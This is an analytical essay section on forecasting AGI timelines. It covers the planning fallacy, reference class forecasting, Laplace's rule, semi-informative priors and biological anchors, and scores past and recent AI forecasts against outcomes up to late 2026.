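### The planning fallacy

People often believe that their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and *Backward planning* lists studies that found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The best-known experiments are by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even their forecasts for the case where everything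 went as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of them finished by then. (The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.)

The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A reader could have made good use of the forecasts by adding about three weeks to each.

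When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about relevant past experience and 3% were about possible future problems. Students could remember earlier delays but attributed them to temporary causes that had little to do with the new task. To test whether using past experience would help people predict, the researchers gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away. A random third first described how close to the deadline they usually finished. Another third did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story of how that would happen.

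| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past had little effect on students' forecasts until they applied it to the task in front of them. Their forecasts were then no longer optimistic on average, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some students now overestimated how long they would take while others still underestimated it. An outside view can therefore correct a group's average forecast without helping anyone tell which members will be late.

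The planning fallacy is also a weak reason to push experts' AGI dates later, because it concerns people's predictions about their own work. In the last of the five studies, observers who predicted when someone else would finish gave dates that were too late. An AI researcher forecasting the progress of a whole field is in some ways more like these observers than like a student predicting when they will finish their own thesis.

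### Reference class forecasting for bridges and railways

Lovallo and Kahneman turned the outside view into a procedure in 2003. *The outside view* quotes its five steps, which amount to the following:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough to give useful statistics and similar enough to the new one.
2. Find out how their outcomes were distributed.
3. Estimate by intuition where the new project belongs in that distribution.
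4. Judge how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes, as a correlation r between 0 and 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average to match.

The last step has a simple formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If similar tunnels took 8 years on average, the engineers expect 4, and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 6 years. If the engineers' intuition has no predictive value, r is 0 and the corrected estimate is the class average of 8 years.

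*Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler method from Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, which compares what past projects were predicted to cost with what they did cost. The same can be done for time. Suppose a city expects to build a tram line in 5 years and has records of 40 earlier lines. Half of them took no more than 1.3 times as long as planned, and 80% took no more than 1.6 times as long. The city would then allow 6.5 years if it accepts an even chance of being late, and 8 years if it accepts only a 20% chance. It doesn't need to know what caused the earlier delays, because the correction works equally well whether planners were honestly optimistic or gave low figures to win approval, which Buehler and colleagues mention as a common motive in public projects.

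The first forecast in project management based on comparison with past cases was for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Flyvbjerg describes it in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, alongside 70 years of cost data from transport projects. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and planners later used it for Crossrail, a railway under London.

Bridges and railways suit the method because engineers have finished many of them using techniques that change slowly, and public records give both the forecast and the outcome. Engineers also know that a railway can be built. General AI has no finished cases, so forecasters have no ratio of actual to planned time to apply. They have to use a rate from some other kind of project, and there are many to choose from.

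### One breakthrough, many classes

The reference class problem is that any single case belongs to many classes, which can have very different rates. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has a different chance of reaching 80 when classed as a smoker than when classed as a marathon runner. A narrower class, such as smokers of that age who run marathons, matches the person more closely but may contain too few people to give a reliable rate. Philosophers used to treat the problem as a difficulty for theories that define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects the other main theories, and that probabilities are always relative to some description of the case. On that view, a forecaster who gives AGI a 15% chance within 20 years should state the description that produced the figure, such as "a goal of a research field".

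For AGI, most of the available rates come from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AGI there means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The table converts each rate to a chance of success within 20 years, on the assumption that the yearly chance is constant:

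| Reference class | Rate or waiting time | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that research fields achieved | median of 75 years | 17% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures, up to 2020 | half resolved within 117 years | 11% |
| Transformative technologies that people were still seeking in 2020 | fewer than 0.5 in 10 per decade | under 10% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | less than 1 in 130 per year | under 14% |
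| Leading AI benchmarks | often within 2 years | over 99% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, since AGI is a goal that researchers in a serious field are trying to reach. The median of 75 years comes from 11 achievements in fields such as physics and medicine. Counting from the start of AI research in 1956, that would be 2031. But a list of successes omits the fields where researchers are still trying or have given up. Allowing for this, Davidson conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years.

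Fusion power is the usual example of a technology that people have called imminent for generations. A class of such cases contains no successes, so it can't give a typical waiting time, only a minimum that grows every year. Davidson instead used unfinished technologies to test whether a method gives probabilities that are too high. If research fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and a method gives each a high chance, it will predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone should expect. The figure of 0.5 is Davidson's expectation, not a count, and the report puts little weight on it.

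The conjectures have the best data. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and resolved. The share still open fell by half every 117 years, so each open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, however long it had already been open. Bergal warns of biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the rate look too high, but especially hard problems may be more famous, which makes it look too low.

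This rate no longer holds. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann posed it. That proof alone would fit the old rate, at which 37% of conjectures stay open for at least 167 years. But a month earlier OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once. At 1 in 170 a year, 706 would be a normal year's output only if mathematicians had about 120,000 such problems open. The comparison is loose because many of these results were less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, but the change is far too large for that to explain. A forecaster using the class in 2025 would have been misled by its long and well-documented record, because that record came from people working without capable AI.

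AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems, have the opposite problem. Sarma and colleagues report that the best systems often score near the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of release. However, designers choose questions just beyond the reach of current systems, because a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them. The two-year figure therefore depends on how far ahead designers aim as well as how fast AI improves. AGI is a different kind of target, because researchers didn't choose it in 1956 for being just beyond the reach of existing systems.

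### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where the outside view applies

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, have argued about this since at least October 2005, in a mailing list discussion headed *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky (2005) held that no past situation is similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He argued that the method needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", like repeated rolls of the same die. He considered anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the conclusion. Hanson (2005) replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He suggested grouping AI with other events that someone predicted while insisting that they were unlike anything before.

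Hanson's suggestion removes the excuse that a case is too special to compare, since many people have made that excuse before. To get a rate from it, though, someone would have to list such predictions without favouring the memorable ones. The same difficulty arose in a later argument on the blog LessWrong. One participant classed belief in an approaching "singularity", a sudden transformation by machine intelligence, with other beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed the singularity with past jumps in the rate of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and concluded that another jump was plausible. Both were taking an outside view, and participants came to call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

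Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for ordinary projects. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long similar projects took and to believe the answer, however long it sounds. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky objects to people who use the phrase to end a discussion without evidence strong enough to settle it. Yudkowsky's practical test is that the outside view works when a forecaster has a dozen past cases that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another.

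Student theses and tram lines pass that test, but AGI doesn't, judging by a table whose waiting times range from 2 to 117 years. This doesn't support confident inside views of AGI either. In the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to put a number on the date would fail. If no class of past cases is close enough to give a rate, a wide range of dates is sensible, and a forecaster who gives a narrow range needs other evidence for it.

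### Estimating from failure so far

One method avoids borrowing a rate from other technologies by using only the fact that researchers have tried for n years without success. It goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For m more years of failure, these fractions multiply and nearly everything cancels:

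(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success within m years is what remains:

P(success within m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so n is 70 in 2026. The chance of a breakthrough in the next 20 years is 20/91, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097, because under this rule the median remaining wait is always about as long as the wait so far.

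The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from 1945, the year Davidson gives for the first digital computer, lowers the 22% to 20%. Counting from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers it to 5%. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises it to 43%. There is a reason for each date, and the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

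Davidson found a more serious fault in the rule's starting assumption. Before any research has taken place, the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody in 1956 should have believed that, and a forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be somewhat too optimistic after 70 failures. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance for the first ten years is 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials. Trial length now makes little difference, since monthly, yearly and two-year trials all give about 22% for the 20 years from 2026.

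### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the series of trials but replaced the 50% with a more reasonable first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Every class in the table above except AI benchmarks informed this choice. Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability assigned before considering some body of evidence, and this one excludes all evidence of how capable AI systems have become. The model generalises Laplace's rule, as a guide by the research group Epoch AI explains.

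If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the formula in the simplest version becomes:

P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess. These are the results for the period Davidson considered, from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, and for the 20 years from 2026:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2046, seen from 2026 |
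|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 64 years. For the same reason, moving the starting date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. A very low forecast therefore has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

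A year of AI research in 2020 also involved far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s, so counting each as one trial is questionable. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial. If AI research grew as fast as American research in general, 4.3% a year, this would give the same answers as counting years. The number of AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year, and growth at that rate makes about 11 trials a year instead of 4. A third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. In Davidson's more aggressive scenario, computation would grow about two-million-fold between 2020 and 2036. That would add 36% to the number of trials since 1956, compared with 25% when counting years.

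The chances of AGI by 2036 under each version were as follows:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036. These 2021 estimates were meant as a starting point for people to combine with what they knew about AI. The Metaculus forecasters who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033 were using the evidence that Davidson had left out.

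The choice of reference class still matters after a forecaster accounts for evidence from current AI. To use an invented figure, suppose a forecaster thinks AI as capable as today's is 20 times as likely to exist in 2026 if AGI is coming by 2046 as if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 raises Laplace's 22% to 85%, a prior of 5.1% to 52%, and one of 1.8% to 27%. Three people who agree completely about current AI could still disagree this much because they chose different reference classes for the period before it existed.

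### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) makes a different comparison, between AI and the human brain, the only kind of system known to have general intelligence. An "anchor" in this method is a reference quantity chosen deliberately, not a number that biases an estimate. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method first uses biological processes to estimate how much computation developers would need to train such a system. It then projects how fast computing will become cheaper, how much developers will spend and how much computation better algorithms will save. The forecast date is when someone could afford the required computation.

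Two of the anchors show how wide the range is. Davidson's report uses a median estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second to match the brain. Over the roughly 10⁹ seconds in 30 years of life, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate of the computation a person needs to grow up and learn. Cotra estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in the course of evolution, 10¹⁷ times as much. If the largest affordable training run grew tenfold every two years, developers would reach the second amount 34 years after the first.

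OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, had used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a third of the lifetime anchor. A forecaster who relied on that anchor alone would have expected AGI almost immediately, while one who relied on the evolution anchor would have expected a long wait. Even a $100 billion training run in 2036, with computing a hundred times cheaper, would use only about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor. Cotra spread the probability over these anchors and several in between, so the forecast depended on the weights as well as on the biology. Developers have since used well over 10²⁴ FLOP, and AGI did not appear at that level, which counts against the lowest anchor but is weak evidence about the others.

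Cotra's own median for transformative AI was about 2050 in 2020 and moved to about 2040 in a two-year update in August 2022. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Cotra's median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years, or about 2036, though that is a somewhat different milestone. Models based on computation have generally moved earlier too, and Sarma and colleagues report that these models' central estimates now fall in the 2030s. The brain and evolution did not change in those years. The revisions came from other inputs and from watching what AI systems could do, which suggests that the biological comparison was never precise enough to keep a forecast stable.

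### A check on anchoring or a new anchor

An estimate taken from past cases doesn't change with the wording of a question. In ESPAI, researchers put the median date for HLMI 17 years later when they were asked for probabilities than when they were asked for dates. Laplace's rule gives 22% by 2046 and 50% by 2097 regardless of which is asked for first, because both figures come from one formula. Other people can also check the inputs. They can object that AI research really began in 1945, or that a list of 11 successful fields leaves out the failures, and then recalculate, which they can't do with an expert's impression that 2040 sounds about right. An expert whose estimate of 2040 came partly from a year in the questionnaire would also have to justify departing from past cases, and might realize they had no reason to. The students who had to connect past assignments to the new one made a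 similar comparison, and it removed their bias.

The objection is that the forecaster chooses the class. The chances in the table of classes run from under 10% to over 99%, so someone who already believes in an early or late date can find a class to support it, perhaps without meaning to mislead. The resulting figure then looks like independent evidence for the belief the forecaster started with. A base rate can also anchor other people's estimates. Suppose an expert privately gives AGI a 60% chance by 2046, then reads a base rate and gives it a weight of 0.36, as people did with the wheel of fortune. The expert would answer 46% after reading Laplace's 22%, or 74% after reading the 99% implied by benchmarks.

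Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different uses of past cases. Past cases are a good test of extreme confidence. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will arrive within five years, or that it won't arrive this century, is claiming much more certainty than any long record of research would justify, and should be able to say what evidence supports the extra confidence. Past cases are a poor source of a median date, because estimates from different reasonable reference classes differ by more than most of the disagreements they would have to settle.

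The experiment suggested earlier for published forecasts could also show whether reference classes inform experts or merely anchor them. Some experts would learn that conjectures had a half-life of 117 years or that benchmarks last about two years. Others would see 117 or 2 presented as a number that a computer had picked at random. If the random numbers moved the experts' estimates as much as the reference classes did, the experts would be responding to the size of the number rather than to the comparison with past cases.

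## How well past forecasts have held up

Nobody can score a forecast of general AI before it arrives, but many related forecasts can now be checked. Some early forecasters predicted human-level AI by dates that have passed without it. Since 2024, forecasters have also made precise predictions about smaller AI milestones, and most forecasters underestimated the progress.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

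Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature and found 257 AI predictions made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the median expert's year in a report of several opinions, or the year to which a forecaster gave 50% probability.

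The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their career.

Forecasts can also stay at "20 years away" for an innocent reason. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median date 20 years away, whether asked in 1970 or 2010. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. But a forecaster should usually lower the yearly chance as years pass without success, as Laplace's rule does, so six decades of "20 years away" would still be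 a bad sign.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just before they die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 18% would have fallen that close by chance if the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected date of death. In a later version of the data, the correlation between predictors' ages and the number of years they expected to wait was −0.017. If people were hoping to be saved by AI, older people would have predicted much shorter waits.

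AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for technologies that would directly save the predictor from death, such as copying a mind into a computer. Pattie Maes, one of the two people the law is named after, reportedly found a close match in predictions of that technology, but nobody kept the data.

### Corrections to the study

The study's best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rested on a mistake. The spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher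 could count as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
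| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the row for others probably rests on fewer than ten predictions. The groups' predictions seem to differ, but this doesn't show that any group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers might give early dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

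AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. The organisation removed duplicates, survey results that had been entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, leaving 65. It replaced the midpoint rule because someone who says "within about 100 years" probably doesn't mean 50. Instead, it used the first year in which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rule. Among predictions made since 2000, the median AI researcher's date was 18 years later than the median AGI researcher's.

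AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the survey dates were later, typically by around a decade. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say, so a collection of quotations will make a field look more optimistic than it is.

Armstrong and Sotala's treatment of failed predictions has a different problem. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. Their distribution looked like that of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same faults. But predictions with short horizons fail first, so they are normally overrepresented among failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2015, six of these nine predictions have failed: three of the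 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total, even though people predicted the same way throughout. AI Impacts concludes that if failed predictions resemble the whole collection, this suggests, if anything, that people's predictions had changed.

Predictions of AI made before and after 2000 look similar, but all six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64. However, in an early survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie, the median answer was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys, although the form seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50. Early AI researchers' reputation for over-optimism may therefore come largely from the few who made public predictions.

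None of this is much evidence about calibration, because most of the predictors gave no probabilities. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser reports the same problem with old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. They were often too vague to judge and rarely stated a degree of confidence, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

### Energy, inventions and politics

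Energy technology has a better record, because experts have given probability ranges for costs that analysts can later look up. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some came from experts and others from simple statistical models. One kind of model assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage per year. Another, known as Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

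cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 20%, three doublings reduce a cost of $100 to $51.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, but both methods underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the median forecast was higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it sounds. If the technologies were independent and each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The actual chance is higher because the same policies and market forces made several of the technologies cheaper at once. Meng and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other periods or technologies.

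Batteries for electric trucks are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts in which the price of a battery pack falls to around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. In the years leading up to 2024, the price fell by a steady 28% each time production doubled.

Experts may forecast better when the question draws on what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. Researchers then matched those ratings to the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. For solar thermal power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they tested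 the method, so these results don't show whether it can predict future costs.

Experts can overestimate new products' chances of success even when they rank the products well. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) followed 559 ideas that inventors had submitted to a Canadian advice service. The service's analysts scored each idea on 37 features and then made an overall judgement. The ideas they rated highly were more likely to reach the market, but the chances of success implied by their judgements were too high. The analysts concentrated on the merits of each idea and neglected the low base rate of inventions reaching the market. An expert can therefore be useful for judging which of two milestones will come first, even if their estimated dates are unreliable.

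Some early forecasts of fusion power were conditional on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with a separate timetable for each level of funding. With the largest budget, a demonstration power plant would run by about 1990. With a much smaller one it would take until about 2005, and with the smallest it might never be built. Funding later fell below even the smallest budget in the plan, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet. The 1990 date can't count as a miss, because the condition for it was never met. Forecasts of AGI often depend on similar assumptions about investment and regulation, and they will be hard to score if forecasters don't state those assumptions.

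Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilistic political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

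The slow-moving subjects limit the comparison with technology. If only 5% of borders change in 25 years, someone who gives every border a 5% chance of changing gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about particular countries. Forecasters can't do the same for a breakthrough that has never happened and whose base rate is disputed.

### Famous pessimists

Books about technology often describe experts who dismissed a breakthrough just before it happened. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people.

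People remember experts' doubts about these breakthroughs because the breakthroughs came. Suppose experts consider 200 difficult goals and give each a 2% chance of success within ten years. If they are perfectly calibrated, about four of the goals will succeed, and the experts' doubts about those four will look mistaken in hindsight. The other 196 forecasts will mostly be forgotten, because people rarely collect correct predictions that nothing would happen. Experts have sometimes predicted a success correctly, too. In 1964 engineers expected a Moon landing within a few years, and it came in 1969.

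The stories do support the narrower conclusion that an expert's failure to see how to solve a problem is only weak evidence that the solution is decades away. Wright was one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject and was already working on the solution.

### AI forecasts since 2024

Recent AI forecasts avoid several of these problems because forecasters gave numbers for defined quantities before anyone knew the results. Many come from LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd compared LEAP's forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026. The comparison is partly a review of Todd's own record, since Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

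| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
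| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. Todd also expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% in 2030, but AI had nearly reached that level by 2026.

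The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the system completes with 80% success. LEAP asked about it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About as much progress as the panel had expected in eight months had appeared in the data in less than three weeks. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which still looked reasonable in October.

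Todd made five formal forecasts with intervals. Three of the intervals contained the outcome or seemed likely to, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so five forecasts are too few to show that Todd was overconfident. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

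Todd gives two reasons the forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster one continued. Todd had also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who has seen the first can easily expect a score of 10% to reach only 12%.

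The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. Scores can't double once they pass 50%, so odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) are a better scale near the top. The odds for these scores were about 0.02, 0.67 and 15.7, which means they grew about 33-fold in the first period and about 23-fold in the second. A forecast of equal gains in percentage points would have been far too low in both periods.

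AI Digest (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. During that period, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. But respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%.

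### Mathematics

The largest misses concern mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament. The superforecasters' median date for a defined level of advanced AI was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. The Olympiad result favours the experts only slightly, because both groups had considered it very unlikely.

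Forecasters expected AI to take longer to solve problems that are still open. The December 2024 ESPAI median was about 2054 for solving one on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

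In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, which concerns fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Williams reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step. General news outlets soon covered the result, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

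If the researchers' 2054 forecast reflected a constant yearly chance of success that reached 50% after about 30 years, that chance was 2.3% a year, or about 4% for the 21 months between the survey and the Navier-Stokes solution. Outcomes with a 4% chance do happen, but this one is a good reason to doubt the forecast. LEAP's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 holds up better, since the experts thought success more likely than not. Spread evenly over 15 years, though, that is only about 6% a year, so they too would have been surprised by a solution so soon.

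In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example when distinguishing progress that needs a lot of work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. They thought the problem's age suggested that nobody was about to solve it, but added that any such prediction would need very wide error bars. The proof came 14 years later, so this caveat was good advice.

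A few people did expect rapid progress in mathematics. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who forecast it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". But singling out Schmidt because he was right about one event is as selective as singling out Rutherford. Judging Schmidt as a forecaster would require scoring all his dated predictions.

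Some of ESPAI's other forecasts were more accurate. In the 2016 round, researchers expected AI to match people at translation by 2024 and at high-school essays by 2026. AI systems wrote passable essays by about 2023, a few years early, and matched people at translation roughly on time.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over all coding work in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions with what happened. A score of 1 means a quantity advanced as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They first put the overall score at about 0.65,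 then raised it to about 0.75 in July 2026 as more data came in.

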